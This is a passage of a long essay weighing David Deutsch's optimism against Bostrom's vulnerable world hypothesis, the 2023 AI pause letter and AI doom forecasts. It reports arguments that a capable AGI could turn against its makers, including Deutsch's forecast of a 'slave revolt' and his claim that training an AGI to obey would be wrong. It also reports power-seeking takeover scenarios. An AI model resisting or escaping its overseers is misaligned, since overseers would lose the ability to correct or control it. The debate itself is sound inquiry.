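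In Naval's *Knowledge Makes the Existence of Resources Infinite* (2021), Brett Hall argues more boldly from europium that people will keep creating new knowledge and with it new resources. Deutsch gives this claim some support in a radio interview on KERA's *Think* (Jordan's transcript, 2012), where he points out that nobody knew uranium ore was a resource until Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. But Hall's claim is itself a forecast about the growth of knowledge, so by Deutsch's standard it needs a good explanation.

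### Forbidden or achievable

Deutsch's explanation has three steps:

1. For any physical transformation, either the laws of nature forbid it or people could achieve it with the right knowledge.
2. People can create the right knowledge, because they are universal explainers, meaning that they can create any explanation that can be created.
3. So people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of nature allow.

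Deutsch supports the first step by arguing that if something stayed out of reach whatever anybody knew, this would be a regularity in nature, and a law would have to explain it. In *The Principle of Optimism*, from the ninth chapter of his book, he applies this to disease. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure can be found. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge making up the patient's personality.

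This step is hard to deny, partly because "the right knowledge" can cover almost anything. You also can't learn much from it about a particular problem until you know whether some law of nature forbids the solution, which may also be hard to find out.

More people will object to the second step. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is stranger than people can imagine, and *The Beginning of Infinity* describes Richard Dawkins as agreeing. On their view, there is no reason to expect human brains to understand everything, and their success so far was luck. Deutsch thinks that people, like computers, are universal machines, and that only the laws of physics limit what they can understand. If he is wrong, some problems could be soluble in principle but not by people.

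### Soluble is not the same as solved in time

Deutsch's principle of optimism states that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge. He introduces it to explain failure rather than promise success. When people try to improve something and fail, he writes in *The Principle of Optimism*, it is because they "did not know enough, in time".

Deutsch's principle does not guarantee that people will solve a problem in time. He says that either the laws of physics forbid people to remove an evil in a given time with the resources they have, or there is a way to do so within those limits. If astronomers discovered an asteroid that would hit the earth in six months, the laws of physics might not allow anyone to build and launch a defense that quickly, even if ten years would have been plenty. Or there might be a way to do it in six months that nobody thought of until it was too late. Both cases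 are consistent with Deutsch's principle.

Deutsch concedes that problems will not always be solved in time to avert disasters, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls it a fallacy to expect that they will. A listener wrote in to the radio program that Jordan transcribed, saying that people have many opportunities to go extinct "regardless of how creative we are" and may not have time to prepare. Deutsch agreed with everything except the word "regardless". He accepted that an asteroid could arrive before people knew how to stop it, and said that people therefore need rapid progress.

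A comment on the LessWrong post *Book Review* complains that Deutsch's arguments would still hold if half the world died tomorrow, as long as enough survivors could read instructions and start again. Another reader replies that this badly misinterprets him. The complaint seems right about the solubility argument taken alone, which leaves out the losses along the way. But it is unfair to Deutsch, who regards each of those deaths as an evil and wants faster progress partly to prevent them.

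Deutsch illustrates optimism with a traditional story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. When a fellow prisoner asks why, he says that within a year the king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape, learn a conjuring trick or persuade the king to change the law. The prisoner needs only one of these things to happen, even if each is unlikely.

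The reasoning is sound. If the prisoner had ten independent ways out, each with a 5% chance of working, he would have about a 40% chance of surviving. But the same arithmetic applies to disasters, so ten independent ways to die at 5% each would give him about a 40% chance of dying. The story also makes optimism look safe. The prisoner lost nothing by making his promise, because the king was going to kill him anyway, but people who gamble on a new technology may have a lot to lose.

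Deutsch also warns against confusing a hard problem with one that people are unlikely to solve. Mathematicians often solve hard problems because the difficulty attracts them, and they may ignore an easy one because it bores them. When John F. Kennedy proposed going to the moon, the rocket needed alloys that nobody had invented. According to Deutsch, rational people could expect success without judging its probability, which nobody could have known at that stage. But the moon program differed from a threat such as an approaching asteroid, because Kennedy chose the deadline and the country could have survived missing it.

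Another objection is that a murderer may know exactly what he is doing. Deutsch would reply that moral knowledge is knowledge too, and he told his radio interviewer that people have made moral progress, for example by coming to see slavery as a great evil. This reply makes the principle harder to refute, because almost any wrong can be described as a lack of moral knowledge in the person who did it, or of practical knowledge in those who failed to stop him. Deutsch does say that the principle would be false if objective progress were impossible in some field, such as morality, so people who doubt that morality is objective will have trouble accepting the principle as he states it.

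### The case against precaution

Deutsch rejects both blind optimism, which is acting as if one knew that nothing bad will happen, and blind pessimism, which is avoiding everything not known to be safe. He equates blind pessimism with the precautionary principle.

One of Deutsch's objections in *The Beginning of Infinity* is that the principle of avoiding whatever is not known to be safe also rules out standing still. Nobody knows that our present knowledge is free of dangerous gaps, or that we are rich enough to deal with unforeseen problems, so standing still is not known to be safe either. Deutsch suggests that people should innovate instead, since that policy would always have helped in the past.

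This is a good objection to the principle in its strictest form, which would forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays one risky product while research continues elsewhere is not following the strict form, so the objection doesn't apply to her.

Deutsch also argues that plans to prevent foreseeable disasters will eventually fail, and that they cannot address unforeseeable ones. For those, people need general scientific knowledge and wealth. He defines wealth as the range of physical changes someone can bring about. He told Walker that fundamental knowledge can protect people from dangers they do not yet know about, while knowledge created for a specific purpose is less likely to. In the radio interview he called sustainability a mistake because it assumes that people could find a way of life that never runs into new problems.

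Deutsch's historical evidence is that all other human species are extinct and every civilization before the present one was destroyed. He thinks a little more knowledge, for instance about hygiene, farming or irrigation, would have saved them. He says Easter Island fell for the same reason, because its society was static and could not correct its mistakes. He knows of no civilization that was destroyed by creating too much scientific knowledge.

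The evidence is good on the dangers of ignorance but weak on the dangers of powerful technology, because those societies had nothing like nuclear weapons or genetic engineering with which to destroy themselves. The fate of the other human species is also more ambiguous than Deutsch suggests. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive out the Neanderthals. If so, the Neanderthals did die out because they knew too little, but their ignorance was fatal partly because *Homo sapiens* knew more.

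Deutsch doesn't object to preparing for a known danger. About twenty years before he spoke to Walker, he said, people ridiculed the idea of defending the earth against asteroids. Astronomers have since set up a basic detection system, but he wants much more, including the knowledge needed to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships. Carl Sagan had argued against developing technology to deflect asteroids because someone could use it to steer one toward the earth. Deutsch thinks having no defense is more dangerous. Both men had a specific danger in mind, and nobody could choose between them just by deciding to be cautious.

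### Wildavsky's forerunner

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a similar case in 1988. *Carrying the Fire* quotes his contrast between trial and error and "trial without error", a policy of allowing nothing new until someone can show that it will do no harm. Wildavsky (1979) had already defended his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in *Trial Without Error*, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

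Wildavsky distinguished *anticipation*, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers, from *resilience*, the ability to recover from them and learn. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of his book, gives examples of anticipation going wrong. If a government blocks nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. If safety rules make flying more expensive, more people drive, which is more dangerous. The review also quotes the lawyer Peter Huber, who claimed that a 15% rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace.

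In his review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman accepted that rich societies are safer than poor ones but doubted that extra wealth always helps. He noted that people lived longer in Utah than in wealthier Nevada, and that infant mortality was higher in the United States than in most industrialized countries. He also thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and resilience. He wrote that anticipation works for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, while resilience may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones.

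This leaves out technologies that are both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. People can't anticipate their dangers well, and may not recover from the first mistake. According to the publisher's summary of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought that learning from error was usually better.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They cannot put a ball back after drawing it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

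His main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed by a newspaper report of this, Leo Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Sooner or later, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred or delusion or just to see what would happen.

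Bostrom's example involves the same ignorance as Deutsch's example about energy. Before anyone had done the physics, nobody could have known whether nuclear bombs would be easy or hard to make. Deutsch concludes from cases like this that forecasts of disaster are often prophecies, while Bostrom concludes that confidence in safety has no better basis.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough from what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is a world much like ours, where governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, states cannot reliably cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them.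 By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bombs that anyone can make are only one possible danger. A technology might give states a strong reason to attack first, or give millions of people a reason to do something that is slightly harmful each time but disastrous in total. It might also go wrong by accident. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield the equivalent of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It yielded 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not add to the explosion.

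Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues that general protection would require much stronger global governance and policing good enough to stop almost any individual. As an example of such policing, he describes everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that computers monitor at all times. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world economic output.

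He does not say that governments should build this now. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends him against readers who miss this by quoting his statement that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

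### Do white balls remove black ones?

Deutsch told Walker that Bostrom's proposals are a recipe for totalitarianism and, even worse, for the destruction of civilization, because only rapid growth of knowledge can save it. He also thinks Bostrom's urn is misleading. He argues that each white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge makes people more resilient. A disease that would have wiped out a medieval city may be a minor problem for one with vaccines.

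Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the balls are black and that this never changes. The chance of surviving 100 draws is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is less than 1%. If people keep drawing, they are almost certain to draw a black ball eventually. But if each white ball drawn reduces the chance that the next ball is black by 1% of its current level, people have about a 37% chance of never drawing a black ball, however long they continue.

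But the danger can shrink too slowly for people to survive indefinitely. If the chance of a black ball is 1 in 100 on the first draw, 1 in 101 on the second, 1 in 102 on the third, and so on, the chance of surviving *n* draws is 99/(99 + *n*). That is 50% after 99 draws and 10% after 891, and it keeps falling toward zero. For people to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the danger must shrink fast enough that the chances of a black ball on all future draws add up to a finite total. Deutsch gives reasons to think that knowledge makes people safer, but he doesn't show that it does so this quickly.

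Deutsch says people should draw faster, but in these examples speed does not change the chance of surviving a given number of draws. Speed does help against dangers from outside the urn, such as asteroids and natural plagues, because people need to find defenses before those dangers arrive. It also helps if enemies will keep drawing anyway, and he notes that "the bad guys" would not observe the restrictions.

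Deutsch also replies that far more people could work on countermeasures than on destroying civilization. He thinks this gives the defenders a natural advantage unless they restrict their own efforts. That seems plausible for many threats, but greater numbers help only if there is a defense to find. In Bostrom's example, the attacker needs only a battery and an afternoon, while the defenders have to protect every city all the time.

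The solubility argument does not guarantee that a defense exists against every destructive technology. If the laws of nature allow a cheap way to destroy cities, people can discover it given the right knowledge, just as they can discover a cure for a disease. Those laws may also allow a cheap defense, but Deutsch's argument does not imply that they do, or that people would find the defense first. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that could protect people from nuclear weapons.

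His case for influencing the order of discoveries is stronger than his case for universal surveillance. He calls the approach *differential technological development*: delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This is consistent with Deutsch's view that countermeasures are valuable, and it doesn't require slowing down science in general.

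It does require people to know something about an invention before they have it. Bostrom admits that this makes no sense if the color of each ball comes as a complete surprise, so he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their color. Popper's argument is a reason to expect that the clues will often be poor, especially in basic science, but sometimes they are quite good. Bostrom's example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, while the benefit might be slightly cheaper nuclear energy. People can recognize that the method would be useful for making bombs without foreseeing its details.

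## The argument turned against AI doom forecasts and limits on AGI

Bostrom's plan depends on early clues about which inventions are dangerous, and Deutsch thinks there are almost none for AGI. In his 2023 conversation with Deutsch, Walker cited an estimate by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that there were roughly 300 AI researchers for each one working on AGI safety, and asked whether that ratio was right. Deutsch replied that talking about an AGI safety researcher is "a bit like saying a starship safety researcher". Nobody knows what technology starships will use, so we can't tell what could go wrong with them.

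### The argument in premises

Spelled out with Popper's help, the argument behind the comparison goes like this:

1. What AGI does to humanity depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, about how minds work, how to align them, how to defend against dangerous ones, and what laws and institutions to have.
2. Nobody can predict the content of that knowledge.
3. A forecast that depends on the content of knowledge nobody has created is a prophecy.
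4. So the forecast that AGI will probably destroy humanity is a prophecy, and nobody has good reason to believe it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the outcome turns on knowledge we don't yet have, and there is a good case for that claim. Deutsch told Walker that once computers are large enough, the obstacle to AGI is the knowledge needed to write the program. Whoever works that out may also learn how such a mind gets its goals, and the answer could make alignment easy or hopeless. Defenses depend on what the attacks turn out to be. Even someone who knew exactly how AGI will work would not know what people will do with it, just as someone who knew that nuclear power was coming would not have known how people would receive it.

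However, people can already draw one conclusion about starship safety from what a starship is for, without knowing its design. A ship that reaches the nearest star within a human lifetime has to travel at roughly a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, each kilogram of the ship carries as much energy as about 100 kilotons of TNT, whatever kind of engine it has, so the ship will be very dangerous to anything in its way.

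People who forecast AI doom think they have an argument of the same kind, because they think instrumental convergence would lead a system to seek power however its designers build it. If they are right, their forecast depends much less on missing knowledge than assumed above. But they have misdescribed AGI if Deutsch is right about what it would be.

Deutsch applies the starship comparison only to AGI. He agreed with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Walker's other guest, that safety in ordinary AI is just part of good engineering. Pinker compared it to a car's steering wheel, which is there to make the car usable and not as an extra safety measure. He expects people to discover the real safety problems as they build particular systems and see the harm they do. Deutsch said that no technology is completely safe, and recalled that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first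 day the public saw one. Learning from accidents suits technologies whose first accidents do limited harm.

### Malthus again

A forecast of AI doom can go wrong as Malthus's forecast of famine did, by assuming that the danger will grow while ignoring what people will learn. Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI will become a thousand times more capable, which would take many inventions, but that people will still be trying to control it with today's methods. Her forecast includes future knowledge about building AI but leaves out future knowledge about controlling it.

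Deutsch made a similar complaint when Walker put to him an argument from the philosopher William MacAskill and others that economic growth of 2% a year can't last 10,000 years. Growth at that rate would multiply output by about 10^86, requiring an implausible amount of output from every atom within reach. Deutsch conceded that a civilization spreading no faster than light can't keep growing exponentially, because the volume it occupies grows only as the cube of time. But he asked why atoms should be the limit, when people might one day make computers out of quarks. He said theories of cosmology change within a decade, so it is absurd to extend the present ones over 10,000 years to reach a pessimistic conclusion.

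A forecast about the next ten or twenty years leaves much less room for surprises of this kind. The forecaster may also have a reason for expecting the danger to grow faster than the remedies. Carlsmith, for example, gives reasons for thinking that alignment is hard, rather than just assuming that alignment research will stand still. A critic has to show what is wrong with those reasons, and comparing him to Malthus doesn't do that. An optimist can also make Malthus's mistake in reverse, by imagining the defenses people will invent and forgetting that they will invent weapons too.

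### Cowen's agnosticism

Tyler Cowen's essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) is less philosophical than Deutsch's case and in some ways more extreme. Cowen argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and no technology changed life radically. He says that American dominance is now under strain and that AI is about to change life radically. His main comparison is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

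Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI doom is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He doesn't want to debate the forecasters on their own terms, because he thinks the debate misleads people. In his view, destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated society holds together. The longer people talk about it, he thinks, the more pessimistic they become. At some point, he writes, your "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull you away. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through a society.

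Deutsch wants people to argue about what would happen if somebody built a certain kind of machine, while Cowen thinks they should stop. Cowen's warning about gloomy stories is plausible as psychology, but if destruction really is easier than creation, that is also a reason to worry. Everyone dies, even though any particular way of dying is unlikely for a given person. Extinction could likewise happen in many ways, so the low probability of each one doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

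Cowen anticipates being asked whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability is ending anyway and people can only decide whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI could help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, whereas waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, since governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

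These are forecasts, and so is his opinion that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Cowen allows that people can predict a new technology's short-term effects, though imperfectly. That exception might cover his view of diplomacy, but it can't cover the overall balance of good and bad, which he says nobody could have known for the printing press. So his case for going ahead rests on his judgment about benefits and rivals, and his agnosticism adds little to it.

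Cowen is also friendlier to safety research than the starship comparison suggests. He supports work on alignment as he would support improving any other technology, and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. He seems to have doubted forecasts of doom independently of his agnosticism. In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world.

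### Hall on *AI 2027*

Brett Hall, who argued from the europium story that people will keep creating new resources, has also criticized *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In a talk, Hall (2025) complained that *AI 2027* simply assumes AI will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning. He says Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known forecasters of AI doom, make the same assumption, and he attributes it to neglect of the philosophy of science.

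A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Followers of Popper object that this only ranks hypotheses somebody has already thought of. A physicist in 1900 could have spent years updating her confidence in Newton's theory of gravity and its known rivals without arriving at general relativity, because it wasn't on her list. If AI systems can only update their confidence in known hypotheses, they can't make the discoveries that the doom scenario depends on.

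Popper would say that nobody can know what AI researchers will discover, whereas Hall says that the forecasters have the wrong theory of how a machine could discover anything. He also criticizes accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, because he thinks they make the same mistake. If he is right, his argument undermines some very optimistic forecasts as well as the pessimistic ones.

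But a machine can work even if its makers misunderstand why. People bred dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Developers with a mistaken philosophy of science could likewise train a system that makes discoveries, so refuting their philosophy doesn't show that they will fail. People have to look at what a system does to find out whether it creates knowledge.

### The letter Deutsch wouldn't sign

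In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in full in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted nobody to develop powerful AI systems until people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

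Deutsch refused to sign the letter. In a post that Upcarta reproduces, he wrote that it read to him like "we shouldn't make anything whose effects we can't prophesy", followed by a proposal to give totalitarian governments and organized criminals a chance to catch up. He expected problems, but he saw no reason why people wouldn't still be facing them in six months, "only worse", and having missed six months of benefits, which would eventually include some saved lives. He added that the benefits would be that large only if AI's effects were as profound as many people expected, which is also unknowable.

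His remark about prophecy fits the letter well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Zvi quotes, asked whether the signatories would have paused the printing press, radio and airplanes for the same reason, and when they would ever know that it was safe to resume. Zvi was glad of the letter but thought it set a standard close to a ban. He would have asked developers to be certain only that they could contain a new system and that it posed no existential risk. That demand is much narrower because nobody has to foresee the system's effects on jobs or politics, though certainty is still a lot to ask about a system that nobody has built.

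Deutsch thought the six-month pause would be harmful, and Zvi thought it would hardly slow progress. Labs could keep collecting data and improving their existing models, then train a better model when the pause ended. At most four organizations could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 in that time, so criminals were not going to overtake them. A rival state is a more serious worry, but Zvi doubted that a lead was worth much if six months could wipe it out. He valued the pause mainly as practice, because he thought labs that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater. If Zvi was right, Deutsch exaggerated the harm, but the pause would have done little directly for safety.

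What people learned during a six-month pause would have determined whether they faced the same problems at the end of it. The signatories expected the labs and outside experts to use the time to work out how to make the next systems safe. Someone who agrees with Pinker that many dangers show up only when a system is built and used would expect people to learn less by waiting. The labs did not agree to the pause, so neither expectation was tested.

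Deutsch ended his post with Charles Darwin, who put off publishing his theory of evolution. According to Deutsch, Darwin was right that its effects would be profound and unpredictable, and that they could include an existential risk to civilization, but he was wrong to delay. Deutsch therefore accepts that new knowledge can be dangerous, but he thinks that not knowing its effects is a poor reason to hold it back. The parallel is not very close, because a book on evolution can only have effects through the people who read it, while the signatories feared machines that might act in ways their makers couldn't control.

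Deutsch doesn't rule out every moratorium. When Walker asked for an example of a technology that it would be right to halt, Pinker suggested research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and Deutsch agreed that there might be an argument for stopping it in some circumstances. But he worries, as he does about Bostrom's proposals, that bad actors won't obey, especially if carrying on would give them a military advantage. He thinks nuclear weapons in the hands of "the good guys" have provided decades in which to deal with hostile states, but that such weapons keep getting cheaper to make. On this view, a lead is temporary and therefore valuable, so a country that has one should be very reluctant to stop.

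### AGIs as people

In his post, Deutsch also accused the signatories of confusing AI with AGI. He doesn't object to safety standards for a tool, but he thinks treating an AGI as a tool would be wrong and dangerous.

He bases this on his view that people are universal machines. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he adds that speed and memory are the only limits on their hardware, so an AGI would have the same range as a person. It could do science and art, fall in love, and be good or evil. If it could think faster than people, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that people could expand their brains that easily.

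Pinker asked why such a machine would mind being a slave. Following David Hume, he thinks that what a system wants is separate from how intelligent it is, so engineers could ask a machine for a new melody or cure without giving it any desire for freedom. Deutsch told Walker's audience that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient," and returned to the example of electricity in 1900. A machine that could think only about subjects its designers considered relevant would never have thought of uranium. To choose among steam, chemistry and sunlight, it would also have needed values that it could change.

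Pinker accepted that the machine's knowledge would have to be unlimited, but asked why its goals would have to be. His position seems stronger. A machine that switches from steam to sunlight has changed its means, but its goal is still to produce electricity. Deutsch could reply that means and ends are hard to separate. An inventor looking for more electricity might realize that people mostly want warm houses, and that insulation would keep them warm more effectively. A machine that could never question its goal would miss this. But this shows only that fixed goals would make a machine less creative in some cases, and a very creative machine with fixed goals might still be possible.

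They also disagreed about whether an AGI would feel anything. Deutsch thinks it would, because he believes that the brain only computes and that a computer can simulate its chemistry as well as its electrical signals. Pinker thinks a perfect simulation might have "no one home", and that nobody will ever be able to tell. If he is right, putting an AGI to work might not wrong anyone. But an AGI that resisted its owners could still be dangerous, even if it felt nothing.

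Deutsch says that if AGIs are people, making them perform huge computations for us is slavery, and the only outcome he can see is a slave revolt. He considers this the most plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe, though he guesses that people will have the sense to avoid it.

In both Deutsch's argument and the standard argument for catastrophe, a very capable system turns against its makers, who can't rely on forcing it to obey. But Deutsch thinks the danger comes from trying to impose goals on an AGI, which he considers a person, rather than from failing to give it the right goals, as in the standard argument. Many alignment researchers would count it a success to train a system to be reliably obedient, but if the system were an AGI, Deutsch would regard that training as a crime and a provocation.

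His forecast is also hard to reconcile with the starship comparison. If nobody can know the dangers of AGI before the technology exists, Deutsch can't know that a revolt is the most likely one. He would presumably say that his forecast follows from a good explanation of what people are, which would make it a prediction and not a prophecy. But then AGI safety researchers can also study the dangers before the technology exists, as Deutsch has already begun to do.

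### Bringing them up

Deutsch wants people to bring AGIs up as members of society. He sees this as a new case of the old problem of how a stable society can make room for creative people. For most of history, societies solved it by suppressing creativity. Since the Enlightenment, he says, some have relied on what Popper called traditions of criticism, which let people challenge ideas and institutions without destroying the society. Nothing like 51% of voters taxing the other 49% into starvation has happened, though skeptics once used that prediction as a seemingly conclusive argument that such a society couldn't work.

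He told Walker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join society would be a crime against the AGI and against humanity. Joining society is the only known way to keep something with those abilities from becoming immoral. It isn't foolproof, but by his estimate at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks people can do even better with AGIs if they take the problem seriously, and that adjusting the law, including education law, will be "imperative" when AGI is close.

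Even at that rate, a world of eight billion people would contain about 80 such people. Society survives them partly because each is a single person who thinks at ordinary speed and has to sleep. An AGI might not have those limits, and if its makers could copy it, they would copy any flaw in its character too. The estimate is also based entirely on human children, who inherit instincts such as affection and shame that evolved long before anyone tried to teach morals. An AGI would have such instincts only if its makers knew how to build them in or it picked them up from people.

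### A convert with reservations

Deutsch's influence has led some people to stop forecasting AI doom, but one can accept his theory of minds without accepting his view of precaution. One blogger announced that he was no longer an AI doomer and then answered hundreds of critics in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. He still thinks AGI will differ in kind from a language model. He expects it to be a universal explainer, so people will be able to reason with it, and "whatever it knows, it can teach us".

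His critics asked what society would do with a serial killer who could think at the speed of light. Serial killers are universal explainers too, and they still kill people. The blogger had discussed this on a podcast with two other skeptics of AI doom. One of them, Vaden, said that a person with a supercomputer is already much like the AGI people fear, because both eventually have to test their ideas in the physical world. For instance, nobody knows why people sleep, and even a very fast thinker would have to recruit participants and build equipment to find out. His co-host Ben Chugg replied that people still do most of their creative thinking "at the speed of meat", in their own heads.

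The Deep Dish blogger sided mostly with Chugg, for a reason that should trouble other followers of Popper. If knowledge grows by guesses and criticism, much of the work happens before any experiment. An AGI that had read every book could do a great deal of that work before it needed a laboratory. Deutsch's point that experiments take time is still a reason to doubt that a machine could improve its own hardware overnight, but it is much less reassuring about a machine that only has to think of a better plan than its opponents.

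He ended up slightly closer to the doomers after the debate. He can't prove that AGI would threaten humanity, but he notes how much suffering people, who are also creative problem-solvers, have imposed on other intelligent species, and he thinks it reasonable to be cautious "this one time". The Deep Dish blogger would like people to have extremely capable AI tools, even if these create frightening new problems, but to fail to create a successor species, at least for now. If AGI is a different kind of thing from a language model, people might be able to keep improving language models without accidentally creating AGI. If general ability instead emerges gradually as developers improve their tools, there may be no obvious point at which to stop.

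## How those who warn of AI catastrophe reply

The Deep Dish blogger thinks caution about AGI is reasonable, although he can't prove that it would be dangerous. People who forecast catastrophe are more confident. They answer the claim that nobody can know by saying that ignorance is no reason to feel safe, that one can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps, that their forecasts are conditional, and that the optimists are making forecasts too.

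### Ignorance and safety

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but it would be strange to conclude that it was harmless.

Alexander couldn't work out the best version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three. In one, hardly anything ever kills all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't unless someone has a strong argument that it will. But the estimate of the danger depends on what we compare AI with. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a danger near zero. Alexander says, however, that a species has given rise to a more intelligent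 one about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a danger near 100%.

Neither comparison is very good. Early humans didn't design their successors, and a species that slowly evolves into another isn't killed by it. The record of past inventions is less reassuring than it seems because, as Bostrom thinks, people may just have been lucky so far. The record also couldn't include human extinction, since nobody would be left to look back on it. And using any such record requires a reason to think that AI is more like a printing press than a new species, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

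Alexander also rejects the argument that doom is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, or buy some uranium and leave. If he listed a hundred possibilities, one of them killing everyone, and treated them as equally likely, that one would get a probability of 1%, and adding a hundred more would halve it. But the danger can't depend on the length of his list. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and he could just as easily have listed a hundred ways for the aliens to kill us.

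On the last reading, we should treat a risk as zero until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet done a study, and the virus turned out to spread that way.

A follower of Deutsch can agree with all of this, because Deutsch asks for an explanation of what would happen, not a number. This position is better than any of the three that Alexander rejects, and the starship example supports it. The starship would frighten us mostly because of what we knew about it. Its builders can cross the space between stars, so they must control far more energy than we do, and we probably couldn't stop them if they meant harm. If astronomers had picked up a faint radio signal that nobody could interpret, we would be just as ignorant about the aliens' intentions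 but much less afraid.

Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance of being true. That rule has the same problem as the list of aliens. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give a 50% chance each to their being entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green, which adds up to 150%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who discussed the pause letter, gave Cowen a more substantial answer. He agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology, and even about GPT-4, but not about AI that is more intelligent than people. He thinks Cowen assumes people will survive unless something specific goes wrong. Mowshowitz argues that the earth suits people because they are the most intelligent things on it and have arranged it for themselves. Once something more intelligent is arranging it, he thinks, things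 will go well for people only if something specific goes right. He therefore believes that most possible futures end in doom, rather than doom being one distant possibility among many.

Zvi also suspects that people could have foreseen some effects of earlier inventions. Someone who thought hard about fire could have made the vague but correct prediction that humans would come to dominate the earth and destroy much of what other animals need. He compares going ahead with AI despite radical uncertainty to boarding a plane when radically uncertain whether it can land safely. He wouldn't board, and if everyone will have to board some plane eventually, he would use the time until then to work on airplane safety.

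Unlike the appeals to ignorance, this argument gives a reason to expect a particular result. Zvi's weakest support for it is that most possible arrangements of matter would be worthless to us. Most arrangements of metal can't fly, but engineers don't pick one at random. His case depends on two other claims, that a more intelligent system would end up in control and that it would want something we don't. Both are about machines that nobody has built yet, so he needs some way of knowing what they would do.

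### Predicting the winner

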